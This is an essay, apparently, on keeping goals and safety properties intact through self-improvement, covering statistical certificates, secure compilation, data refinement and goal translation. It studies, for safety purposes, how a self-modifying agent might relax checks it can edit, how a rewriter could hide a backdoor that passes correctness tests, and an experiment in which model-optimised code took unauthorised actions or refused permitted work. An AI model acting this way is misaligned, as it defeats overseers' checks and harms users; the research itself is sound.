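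A checker that requires proof will miss infinitely many improvements. For some programs p and q, showing that q improves on p requires proving that p never outputs 1, which may mean proving that p runs forever. No fixed set of true axioms that a checker can use proves every true statement of that kind.

When a compiler misses an optimisation, the program runs slower but still does its job. An agent that accepts only proved rewrites gives up more than speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from changes such as a more precise editing tool and making several attempts at a task. The value of these changes depended on how a particular language model behaved, so an agent that required proof would have rejected them. People routinely adopt changes on the strength of experiments, although Schmidhuber argues that humans "cannot do much either" if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof.

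How many rewrites an agent must reject also depends on what the proof has to show. If it only has to show that a rewrite never breaks the revocation rule, the file-opening agent could accept a new lookup method without proof of its speed, and test the speed separately. The agent would then use proof to enforce the rule and tests to choose which of the permitted changes to keep. This works only for properties that someone can state and prove.

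### Sharing out a risk budget

If an agent relies on tests, small risks accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, the chance that 1,000 rewrites are all sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The total risk can nevertheless stay below a fixed limit forever, if later rewrites have to pass stricter tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate, which is evidence that a candidate scores better than the current version on average. For a total risk of 5%, the k-th test may have a probability of at most

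α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

of accepting a candidate that is not an improvement. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the thousandth about 0.000005%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the endless sum comes to exactly 5%. The chance that the agent *ever* accepts a non-improvement is therefore at most 5%. The tests need not be independent of one another, because the probability that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Failed attempts count towards k as well, or an agent could keep retrying a bad candidate until it got lucky.

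Stricter tests need more data. By a formula in the same paper, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of two percentage points. About 158,000 are enough for the thousandth test, which is less than three times as many, although its permitted error is 500,000 times smaller. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and better tests can use fewer comparisons. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried each agent on at most 200 tasks.

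An agent that cannot collect more evidence for later rewrites is much worse off. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a classifier that labels each proposed change safe or unsafe from a fixed set of features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, lowering the chance of accepting an unsafe change also lowers the chance of accepting a safe one. When the permitted error shrinks as fast as α_k, the classifier accepts only finitely many improvements on average, however long it runs.

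In one of Scrivens's examples, there are a million safe changes and the permitted error is one in a million each time. The best classifier accepts about 87 of the changes, while a verifier that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000. So refusing whatever lacks a proof may block fewer safe changes than relying on a weak test, if proofs are available for a good share of the changes. Scrivens obtained such proofs for small adjustments to GPT-2, an early language model, by staying within a set distance of settings known to be safe. For larger adjustments, the method relied on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour could change, so the guarantee depended on those estimates being accurate.

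### What a statistical certificate assumes

The 5% bound holds only if the tasks in each test are a fair sample from one fixed distribution, drawn after the candidate is final. The scoring rule must also stay the same, and the agent must be unable to alter the code that runs the tests or keeps count of the risk. Under these conditions, Wu and colleagues guarantee that with 95% probability the average score never falls, but not that it ever rises.

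An agent's average performance can improve even if it occasionally fails disastrously. For example, a new version of the file-opening agent might answer most requests better but still open a revoked file once in a million requests. Testing the revocation rule directly gives only limited assurance. If the agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 requests, but not that it never does. A proof about the program covers all requests, including those we never tested.

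Self-improving systems also tend to reuse one benchmark, so later candidates are adapted to the tasks used to evaluate them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that withholds the scores and tells the agent only which candidate, if any, won each round. The benchmark can then influence later candidates only through this list of decisions, and the method divides the permitted risk among all the lists that could have occurred. For example, with eight candidates per round, one success in the first three rounds could have happened in 24 ways. Each leads to eight new comparisons, so the risk set aside for this case has to cover 192 comparisons.

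In the experiments, agents spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest cover. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Under the new rule, every accepted change was a real improvement, and the final programs performed almost as well as the best of the others. However, as the number of possible histories grows, the rule accepts only increasingly large gains.

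Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider it too cautious to limit the chance of even one error. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. On three benchmarks, 46% of accepted updates were inferior under a rule that accepted any higher-scoring update, compared with 3% under TRUST. This is a sensible target for ordinary performance, where a later update can make up for a bad one, but it suits goal preservation less well. With a 5% limit, five of an agent's 100 accepted updates might be harmful, and a single update that changes the goal could affect how the agent chooses all later updates.

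The assumption of a fixed distribution is the hardest to keep for an agent that acts in the world. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that using a new version can change the situations in which people judge it. The paper corrects its tests for this effect but doesn't prove that the whole scheme is safe.

### When self-improvement destroys the ability to learn

An agent can also improve its score at every step while losing the ability to learn from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree lets the polynomial change sign more often, so the best fit to the existing data never gets worse and usually improves. An agent that raises the degree whenever the fit improves may therefore keep raising it. A polynomial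 of degree 9 can match any labels, even random ones, on ten different numbers, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples on which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of labels. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. If a family's VC dimension is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor close to the best in the family, wherever the examples come from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors its rewrites could reach has finite VC dimension.

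Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough to guarantee learning. An agent that holds only one predictor at a time always has a VC dimension of 0, but if its rewrites can lead to any predictor, it can still fit random labels. The guarantee covers every possible source of data, so an agent without it may still do well on the sources it meets.

As a remedy, the paper sets two conditions for accepting a rewrite. The rewrite must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin that allows for sampling error, and the new predictors must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before seeing those data. Because the error estimate holds for the whole family, the agent can reuse the validation data for every rewrite. With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, so the agent must eventually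 stop accepting rewrites. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites.

To go further, the agent would need a larger family, which gives it a reason to relax the conditions if it can edit them. The conditions therefore need protection, as any checker does, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved how to protect the rule that protects them.

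## Does the guarantee hold when the environment changes or turns hostile?

A compiler proof, unlike a statistical certificate, doesn't depend on which inputs a program receives, so a user who sends malicious requests can't break it. But semantic preservation is a guarantee about whole programs, and an agent usually runs alongside libraries, plug-ins and other software that its developers didn't write.

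### Other code on the same machine

A program's *context* is the other code it is linked and runs with. Suppose the file-opening agent's source language keeps its permission list private, so that other code can send requests but can't access the list. Ordinary machine code doesn't enforce this. After compilation, a malicious plug-in in the same memory could put a revoked file back on the list, and the agent would open it. Abate and colleagues describe a similar risk for verified encryption libraries, which are used inside web browsers and servers that contain millions of lines of older C code. An attacker who exploits a memory error in that code can read the library's private key, regardless of what its developers proved about its source code.

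*Robust preservation* is a stronger requirement that covers such attacks. Write K[S] for the program S linked with the context K. S satisfies a property *robustly* if K[S] satisfies it for every K. A compiler robustly preserves trace properties if, for every source program S with compiled form C and every trace property P,

(for every source context K: K[S] ⊨ P) ⟹ (for every target context K′: K′[C] ⊨ P)

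Source contexts obey the rules of the source language, while target contexts can be any code in the target language. Abate and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention properties:

for every K′ and every trace B: K′[C] ⇓ B ⟹ there is a K with K[S] ⇓ B

In other words, for every attack on the compiled program, some attack on the source program must produce the same trace. This follows from the first condition. Let P be the set of all traces that S can produce in any source context. S satisfies P robustly, so C must too. Every trace of K′[C] is therefore in P, so S can produce it in some source context.

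The compiled agent fails this test because the plug-in makes it produce the trace "grant, revoke, request, open", which no source context can make the original agent produce. The traces have to record who caused each event, because otherwise a context could break the rule by opening the file itself. The agent's developers can then hope to prove that no other code can trick the agent into opening a revoked file, but they can't prove that the file stays closed.

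Robust preservation protects only properties that the original agent satisfied in every source context. If a plug-in written in the source language could trick the original agent, the successor may be just as easy to trick.

To meet the condition, developers typically need barriers such as separate processes or extra checks when control passes between programs. For trace properties, the barriers must stop other code from altering the program's data. For secrecy, which is a hyperproperty, they must also stop it from reading the data. This is because a source context can guess a secret correctly and so imitate any single run in which an attacker reads it, but one guess can't match two runs with different secrets.

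### Why full abstraction is not enough

Earlier research on secure compilation concentrated on *full abstraction*. A compiler is fully abstract if, for any two source programs S₁ and S₂ with compiled forms C₁ and C₂,

no source context can tell S₁ from S₂ ⟺ no target context can tell C₁ from C₂

A fully abstract compiler can protect secrets. If no context can distinguish a program that uses a secret key from one that doesn't, the program keeps the key secret, and the compiler preserves that secrecy.

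Full abstraction doesn't protect properties other than program equivalence. Abate, Busi and Tsampas (2020) show this with a short example in *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation*. Source programs take a truth value and output a number. The target language has only numbers, so the compiler represents the truth values as 0 and 1, and it makes every compiled program output 42 when given any other input. A source program that always outputs 0 will never output 42 in any source context, but a target context can give the compiled version the number 7 and get 42. The compiler is still fully abstract because every compiled program responds to these extra inputs in the same way, so they don't help a context tell two programs apart.

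Abate and colleagues prove that a slight variant of this compiler also satisfies ordinary correctness, even when developers link its output with other compiled source code. Only a context that does something impossible in the source language triggers the fault. A rewriter that gave every successor the same backdoor could pass both tests in this way.

Robust preservation doesn't imply full abstraction either. Suppose target contexts can read a program's code and source contexts can't. A source context can't distinguish two programs that differ only in instructions that never run, but a target context can read their code and send each a different input. The target context still can't make either program do anything that a source context couldn't, so a compiler can robustly preserve every hyperproperty and still fail to be fully abstract. For an agent whose code others can inspect, robust preservation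 is the more realistic aim.

### Promises with conditions

Many programs can't be isolated because they have to share data with other programs. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) proposed adding two conditions to the specification of such a program. The *rely condition* states what the program may assume about changes made by the others, and the *guarantee condition* limits the changes it makes itself. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (Hayes, 2016) describes both conditions as relations between the states before and after a step.

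In one of Jones's examples, several tasks search for the first item in an array that passes some test. Each task checks its own share of the positions, and a shared variable t holds the lowest successful position found so far. Each task relies on the items in its share staying the same and on t never increasing. It guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position whose item passes the test. Before anyone writes the tasks, the developer proves that each task's guarantee implies what the others rely on.

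If a rely condition fails, the specification no longer constrains the program, much as CompCert's theorem stops constraining a compiled program once the source program triggers undefined behavior. Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring (2021) combine these conditions with the refinement calculus so developers can derive concurrent programs from specifications step by step.

The file-opening agent's cache depends on a rely condition about the version number. Let L be the list of permitted files and n its version number, and let L′ and n′ be their values after a step by the surroundings. The condition is

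(L′ = L and n′ = n) or n′ > n

So every revocation must raise the version number, not just change it. If the number went from 5 to 6 and back to 5 while the owner revoked a permission, it would match the number the agent had stored, and the agent would reuse an outdated "yes".

Jones allows developers to replace a program with one that relies on less or guarantees more, but the caching agent relies on a condition that the original did not. It is therefore a valid replacement only if the original specification already included that condition. A checker that compared rely conditions would force someone to state it.

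### A new way to lose permission

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment on almost exactly this kind of cache. The researchers had language models repeatedly rewrite small Python programs that must check permission before acting. Each history of rewrites begins with a correct program, the *founder*. In every generation, a fixed language model, the *editor*, proposes two revised versions, and a selection rule decides which version runs next.

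The full set of tasks has four families: releasing data to logged-in users, writing files inside an authorised folder, using tools within approved limits, and acting on a user's consent. The environment records every action independently, so a program can't hide a forbidden one. It can't pass by refusing everything either, because full correctness includes completing permitted work. In the tests most relevant here, a full permission check takes 12 units, while reading the version number of a single permission, or *token*, takes 1. Editors told to reduce the units used therefore have a reason to add a cache.

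For the main test, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced 24 histories. During the first four generations, the system tested candidates on the full initial suite. The researchers then introduced a new dependency. In half the histories, a permission came to depend on an earlier one, as when an employee passes their access on to an assistant. Revoking the employee's access now cancelled the assistant's too, but the version number of the assistant's token didn't change. In the other half, a resource could move to a classification above the token's clearance, again without any change to the token.

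Of the 24 programs that GPT had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Sonnet's programs tended to refuse permitted requests instead, and Qwen's remained correct. All 72 founders also remained correct, because they queried the permission service every time.

GPT's failures don't seem to reflect careless editing. In a separate experiment on consent and tool approval, where the rules stayed the same, all 792 versions selected in its histories were fully correct. A formal proof wouldn't have prevented the failures. It would have remained valid, but only for the old permission service, in which every loss of permission changed the token's version number.

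### When old scores keep unsafe code running

The researchers gave the editors the new rules and extra tests as soon as the change took effect. When new versions had to pass the current tests, the unsafe programs were gone by the next generation. But when the system chose from an archive using results recorded before the change, all 22 unsafe programs stayed in use for the remaining six generations. The system made 132 unsafe selections this way, and in 123 of them a correct new proposal was available.

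Rechecking only the program that the editor was about to revise left all 22 unsafe programs in use, but rechecking the program that was about to run removed them, even when the editor was still revising an unsafe program.

A second experiment used existing self-improvement software, namely OpenEvolve and the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that choose parents and maintain the archive. In 22 of 48 histories (the same number by coincidence), the system kept using an unsafe program through iteration 100 because it relied on old scores, even though the archive contained a correct alternative. In one history, it kept choosing a program from iteration 3 that had a recorded score of about 0.108 but scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were already in the archive. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from iteration 13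 before the editor wrote any new code.

The table below compares the 48 histories after 60 iterations, with and without updated scores. The "new combinations" are sequences of events that the researchers composed separately and never used for selection or feedback.

| Scores used | Known tests: unsafe | Known tests: fully correct | New combinations: unsafe | New combinations: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
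| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored an answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, the program updated the number when it handled a request for A but kept the old answer for B. On the next request for B, the number matched, so the program reused the outdated answer. The file-opening agent avoids this error by emptying its whole cache when the numbers differ.

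### What to run when every candidate fails

Leroy's construction keeps the old program whenever the validator rejects the new one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* measures what happens when the old program is no longer fit to run. The researchers gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 programs that had already failed, with the rules unchanged. In 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet, the current program and both proposals failed the tests. In all of these cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the founder restored safety.

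But an older version that once passed can be unsafe under new rules. In each of the 72 histories with the new dependency, the researchers looked up the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and another 15 were wrong in other ways. In a further test, a new requirement for a receipt made every earlier program wrong, including the founder. The safe choice was then to pause until the editor produced a program that passed, which took one generation in 23 of the 24 histories and two in the other.

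Recovery also depended on which program the editors revised. The three weaker editors that had produced the 42 failed programs left 14 of them unsafe after six generations of revising the current version, but only one when they revised the founder instead. The choice made almost no difference for GPT and Sonnet, since they repaired nearly everything either way.

These safeguards made the programs somewhat less efficient. In the largest experiment, which had 288 histories per method and no new dependency, editors that sought lower costs under looser testing cut them by an average of 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and costs fell by an average of 43.4%, not counting the cost of the tests.

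The experiments cover small, purpose-built tasks with correct founders and correct tests. A separate trial with airline and retail customer-service agents didn't show that unauthorised actions became more common as the agents evolved. The mechanism may still be widespread. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, concludes that legitimate memories, skills and other stored information can become unsafe when an agent reuses them outside the conditions in which they were valid.

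### Where verified systems have failed

Software with machine-checked proofs has failed before because of unstated assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols that keep the copies consistent. By comparison, bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs contained 12 protocol bugs in one year.

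Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the *shim layer*, the thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Of the other five bugs, two were in specifications or tests of correct behaviour, and three were in the tools that run the proofs.

Several failures came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a user could see a reply without the request that prompted it. In Verdi, code generated from the verified part ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use. Axon's use of a reserved register was a similar failure.

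IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. The developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the requirement differently. A fault in IronFleet's build tool also made it report success for incorrect programs whenever the prover crashed.

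The shim layers, specifications and helper tools came to only a few hundred lines, so thorough testing is practical. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, likewise said in 2026 that programs based on Raft, the protocol Verdi implements, are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions, even when the underlying design has a formal proof.

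### Which assumptions could an agent monitor?

An agent can monitor assumptions about things it can observe. It can check that a version number never falls, number its messages to detect lost or duplicated ones, and measure how much memory is left. A caching agent can also test its cache by sometimes asking the permission service even when it has a stored answer.

In the experiment, a full check followed by the action takes 13 units, while reading the version number and acting on a stored answer takes 2. If the agent rechecks a random tenth of its stored answers, the average rises to 3.2 units, still far below 13. But if a stored "yes" becomes outdated and requests continue, the agent will act on it nine times on average before a recheck reveals the error. Such monitoring limits the damage, whereas the revocation rule allows no violations.

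Random rechecks would have detected the new dependency, which nobody had anticipated, because they compare answers regardless of why they might differ. Monitoring the rely condition for L and n would have missed it. When someone revokes an earlier permission, the assistant's own record and its version number stay the same, so the condition still holds, but the record is no longer enough to determine whether the assistant has permission. The original file-opening agent would fail here too, since it reads only its own list. The founders in the experiment succeeded because the service they asked took the earlier permission into account.

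The developers could have stated in advance that nothing affects a permission except events that raise its version number. This would have been a useful warning, but it rules out an unlimited range of other causes, which the developers couldn't have listed in full for the agent to watch.

The receipt requirement is harder still, because it changed what counted as correct behaviour. Even programs that asked the permission service every time violated it, so comparing stored answers with current ones would not have revealed the problem. Nobody could have written a specific assumption about receipts before the rules included them. The agents in the experiment recovered because the researchers gave them the new requirement and tests for it. In ordinary use, someone has to notice that the requirements have changed and tell the agent, which has no reason to pause until then.

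## Can a goal be carried over when the agent's description of the world changes?

The revocation rule is written in terms of files. Suppose a successor of the file-opening agent stores text as a pool of paragraphs, many of which belong to several documents. The owner, requests and permissions are the same, but nothing in the successor's program is called a file. To apply the rule, someone has to decide which of the successor's actions count as opening a file.

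Compilation raises a simpler version of this problem. A source program may use truth values, sets and numbers of any size, while a processor has only strings of bits. A proof that a compiler is correct therefore needs a rule that relates the program's values to the processor's bit strings.

### Sets stored as lists

*Data refinement* replaces a program's data with a different representation. The classic source is Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972). An *abstraction function*, Abs, maps each new representation to the old object it stands for. If a program stores its set of permitted files as a list, Abs maps both "memo, plan" and "plan, memo" to the set {memo, plan}, because a set has no order. The function has to run from the new description to the old one because many lists can stand for the same set.

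For every operation f on sets and its replacement f′ on lists, the developer proves

Abs(f′(x)) = f(Abs(x))

In other words, changing the list and then reading off the set gives the same result as reading off the set and changing that.

In *Data Refinement in Isabelle/HOL*, Haftmann, Krauss and colleagues discuss a removal operation that deletes only the first copy of an item from a list. Removing "memo" from the list "memo, plan, memo" leaves "plan, memo", which still represents a set containing the memo. In the file-opening agent, revoking access to the memo would therefore have no effect. The operation correctly implements removal from a set only for lists without duplicates, so the developer must also prove that every operation keeps the list free of them.

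Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study systems that keep running. Their *refinement mapping* takes each state of the new system to a state of the old one with the same visible part. Each step of the new system must map to a step of the old one or to no change. Such a mapping may not exist even when the new system behaves correctly. Suppose the old system counts clock ticks forever but displays only the last binary digit of the count. A new system that just alternates between 0 and 1 looks the same from outside, but the count cannot be calculated from its state. Abadi and Lamport prove that, under certain conditions, developers can always make a mapping possible by adding auxiliary variables, such as a record of past events. An agent whose goal depends on the count would also need such a record if its new model kept only the last digit.

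Developers can freely choose how to interpret data inside a program. *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013) explains that any relation between old and new data will work if all the operations use the same one. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2023) give an example in which a program should add a character to a set but stores an encrypted version of it. The code has a bug if Abs reads the stored characters literally, but is correct if Abs decrypts them first.

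This freedom ends where the program meets the outside world. Abadi and Lamport imagine one specification that sets a register to −3 and another that sets it to the bits 1111100. Whether the second implements the first depends on how the bits are read, since they mean −3 under one common convention for negative numbers and −4 under another. An agent's goal usually concerns the outside world, so translating it also requires an agreed interpretation.

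### Which new events count as which old ones

The compiler theorems described so far mostly compare traces made of the same events. Abate and colleagues generalise them with a *trace relation*, written s ~ t, which states that the new trace t counts as a version of the old trace s. A compiled program C is correct for its source S if

for every t: C ⇓ t ⟹ there is an s with s ~ t and S ⇓ s

If ~ means "is identical to", this is ordinary semantic preservation. With any other relation, a property of the old program may not even make sense for the new one, so it needs translating. The relation determines two translations, one in each direction:

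- τ(P) = all new traces t such that s ~ t for some s in P
- σ(Q) = all old traces s such that every t with s ~ t is in Q

If the old program satisfies P, the new one satisfies τ(P). To ensure that the new program satisfies Q, developers need only prove that the old one satisfies σ(Q). Abate and colleagues show that each of these statements, made for all programs and properties, is equivalent to correctness under the relation.

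Suppose a successor of the file-opening agent can answer a request by withholding the file, opening it for reading only, or opening it for editing. The developers decide that "deny" corresponds to "withhold" and that "open" corresponds to both "read" and "edit". For a single request, the translations are as follows.

| Proved of the original, P | Guaranteed of the successor, τ(P) |
|---|---|
| It denies | It withholds |
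| It opens | It allows reading or editing |

| Wanted of the successor, Q | To be proved of the original, σ(Q) |
|---|---|
| It withholds | It denies |
| It allows reading or editing | It opens |
| It never allows editing | It denies |
| It allows reading only | Impossible |

The revocation rule translates well. After a revocation, the successor may allow neither reading nor editing until the owner grants permission again. But the original program didn't distinguish reading from editing, so a proof about the original can rule out editing only by showing that it denies the request altogether. If the developers instead relate "open" to "read" alone, a correct successor can never allow editing. To choose between these relations, the developers must decide what the owner meant by permission, which they can't determine from either program.

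### Running out of memory and gaining new powers

CakeML's exception for running out of memory amounts to a relation of this kind, in which only the new traces can contain the event "out of memory". Two traces are related if they are identical, or if the new one matches the old one up to some point and then ends with "out of memory". The old trace "request, deny" is therefore related to an identical new trace and to three others, which end with "out of memory" before the request, after the request or after the denial.

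The revocation rule still holds if the compiled program can run out of memory, because stopping early never opens a file. "Every request gets an answer" weakens to "every request gets an answer unless memory runs out". If the developers want a program that never runs out of memory, σ maps that requirement to the empty set of source traces, so no proof about the source program's traces can show that the compiled program meets it.

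A more capable successor may also have new kinds of action. Abate and colleagues study a relation that ignores them, so that s ~ t if deleting the new events from t leaves s. The guarantee then covers only the old events and lets the program take any new actions between them. Even if the new traces recorded copying, the successor that leaves every file in a public folder would be correct under this relation, as long as it answered requests as before. The developers could prevent this by treating a copy as a form of opening, so that the revocation rule would forbid copying a revoked file. They would have to make such a decision for each new kind of action.

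### Relations that prove nothing

If every old trace is related to every new one, the correctness theorem is true of every compiler, including one that turns all programs into the same malicious program. That mistake is easy to spot. Abate and colleagues give a less obvious relation with the same defect:

s ~ t if some program can produce s and its compiled form can produce t

Suppose a compiled program produces a trace t. Its source program has at least one trace s, and s ~ t by definition, so the compiler is correct whatever it does. An agent could make the same mistake if it worked out the relation by observing what its successor did in place of the old behaviour, because anything the successor did would then count as a translation of what the original did.

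Calculating τ for a few important properties reveals the problem with both relations. When every trace is related to every other, τ turns any property that some trace satisfies into "anything may happen". But calculating τ doesn't reveal the problem with a relation that is precise and wrong. Suppose the relation matches "deny" with "open" and "open" with "deny". No information is lost, and the theorem isn't trivial, since most successors would fail it. Yet a successor that passed would open exactly the files that the original refused to open. A reviewer would have to know what "open" and "deny" mean to see the mistake.

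### Translating a utility function

An agent that learns about the world may have to replace its whole model, not just the names of its actions. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls it an *ontological crisis* when a goal defined in the old model has no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may contain no atoms.

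De Blanc's solution resembles an abstraction function. Let U be the utility function on the old model's states, and let φ map each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and scores the two maps together. Starting from a state in either model, it translates the state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The closer this result is to the first model's own prediction, the better the score. The score also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe.

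He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then discovers a fifth. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, produced this φ as its best result:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
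| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Under the translated goal, the agent should stand at the new right end, as one would hope.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, is impractical for large models, and requires both models to use the same sensors and actions. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. By design, φ depends only on the structure of the models, not on the states' names. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, and can turn the coin over but never see it. Swapping heads and tails changes none of the model's predictions, so the correct translation and the reversed one get the same perfect score.

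A goal defined by the agent's own inputs would not need translating, since the inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the rewards it receives, has a goal of this kind. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Concepts that different models must share

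A more recent proposal looks for concepts that any adequate model must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
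- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with two well-separated regions as the observations. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no information about the details of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can always express its variable Λ in terms of the second agent's variables, whatever those are, exactly when Λ is a natural latent. The second agent's hidden variables also satisfy mediation, so they must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes the value of a natural latent, which can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂, so the second agent's variables determine Λ. Conversely, the second agent might use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, or X₂, so a variable that is certain to translate must be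 recoverable from either one. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

This is encouraging for de Blanc's thermostat, because temperature could carry over even if atoms did not. The sealed coin fails the redundancy condition, since no observation reveals which side is up. Many other goals may fail it too, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but an agent often changes its model because the old one predicted badly. The models may disagree about other things, so the proposal works best for concepts tied to observations that the old model predicted well.

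*Math for AI safety* calls natural latents a first answer to whether two models that predict equally well must have translatable concepts. It also mentions another approach, Eisenstat's *condensation*, which studies how concepts form out of an agent's predictions.

### Who certifies the translation?

A trace relation is part of a theorem's statement, so it belongs to the trusted base like the rest of the statement. Someone other than the agent has to specify or review it, preferably before seeing the successor.

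Software tools can do part of this work. Data refinement usually requires a *refinement manager*, a trusted program that checks whether the user has proved the equation for every operation. Haftmann and colleagues do without it by generating the new code directly from the proved equations. If a proof is missing, the corresponding code is not generated, so the gap does not produce wrong code. The user still has to choose the abstraction function.

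People can review a relation only if they understand both sides of it. De Blanc points out that programmers will usually understand a model they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent has learned. He suggests that they specify a family of possible models and have the goal translated into each one before they turn the agent on. They could then inspect the translations while the agent was still harmless, but if the agent later learned a model outside the family, it would have no translation of the goal for that model.

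An overseer might also try to reconstruct the successor's model from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem that allows this for agents that are competent enough, and the reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. But the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so it can't confirm that the goal has survived. The reconstructed model is also written in variables that the overseer would again have to interpret.

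### Many translations in a row

Abate and colleagues show that if one rewrite is correct for one trace relation and the next is correct for another, the two together are correct for the combined relation. That relation links s to t if the first relation links s to some intermediate trace and the second links that trace to t. But the guarantee can weaken at each step. Suppose an agent keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees, and each rewrite may change the recorded temperatures by up to one degree. After one rewrite, the guarantee is 17 to 23 degrees, and after ten it is 8 to 32, even though every rewrite has a valid proof. Ordinary refinement doesn't have this problem, because identical traces remain identical through any number of steps.

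De Blanc's maps can blur a goal in a similar way. Suppose the corridor agent wants to stand at the second of the four positions, so it gives that position a utility of 1 and the others 0. After the agent translates this goal into the five-position model and back, the second position has a utility of about 0.85 and the third about 0.14. After ten round trips, the utilities are about 0.47 and 0.45, so the agent hardly cares which of the two it occupies. The goal of standing at the right end barely changes, because the agent's sensors identify that position in both models.

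An agent can avoid this accumulation by keeping its first model and goal and translating directly from them each time it changes models. Each new goal is then only one translation away from the original, but that translation is harder, since a model with four positions may share little with its latest replacement except the two ends of the corridor.

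## Is preserving behaviour the same as preserving values?

An agent could avoid translating its goal by making sure that every successor behaves exactly as it would have behaved itself.

### The case for yes

Suppose two agents respond identically to every possible history, meaning every sequence of past actions and observations. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, they have the same policy. In the same environment they produce each history with the same probability, so for any utility function u,

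expected u with the first agent = expected u with the second agent

If two agents would behave identically in every situation, observing their behaviour could not reveal a difference in their values, and nobody affected by them would have a reason to prefer one to the other.

The argument covers learning too, because a learning agent still follows one fixed policy. But it assumes the environment reacts only to what the agents do. A program that reads its opponent's code, as FairBot does, could treat two agents differently even if they behave identically.

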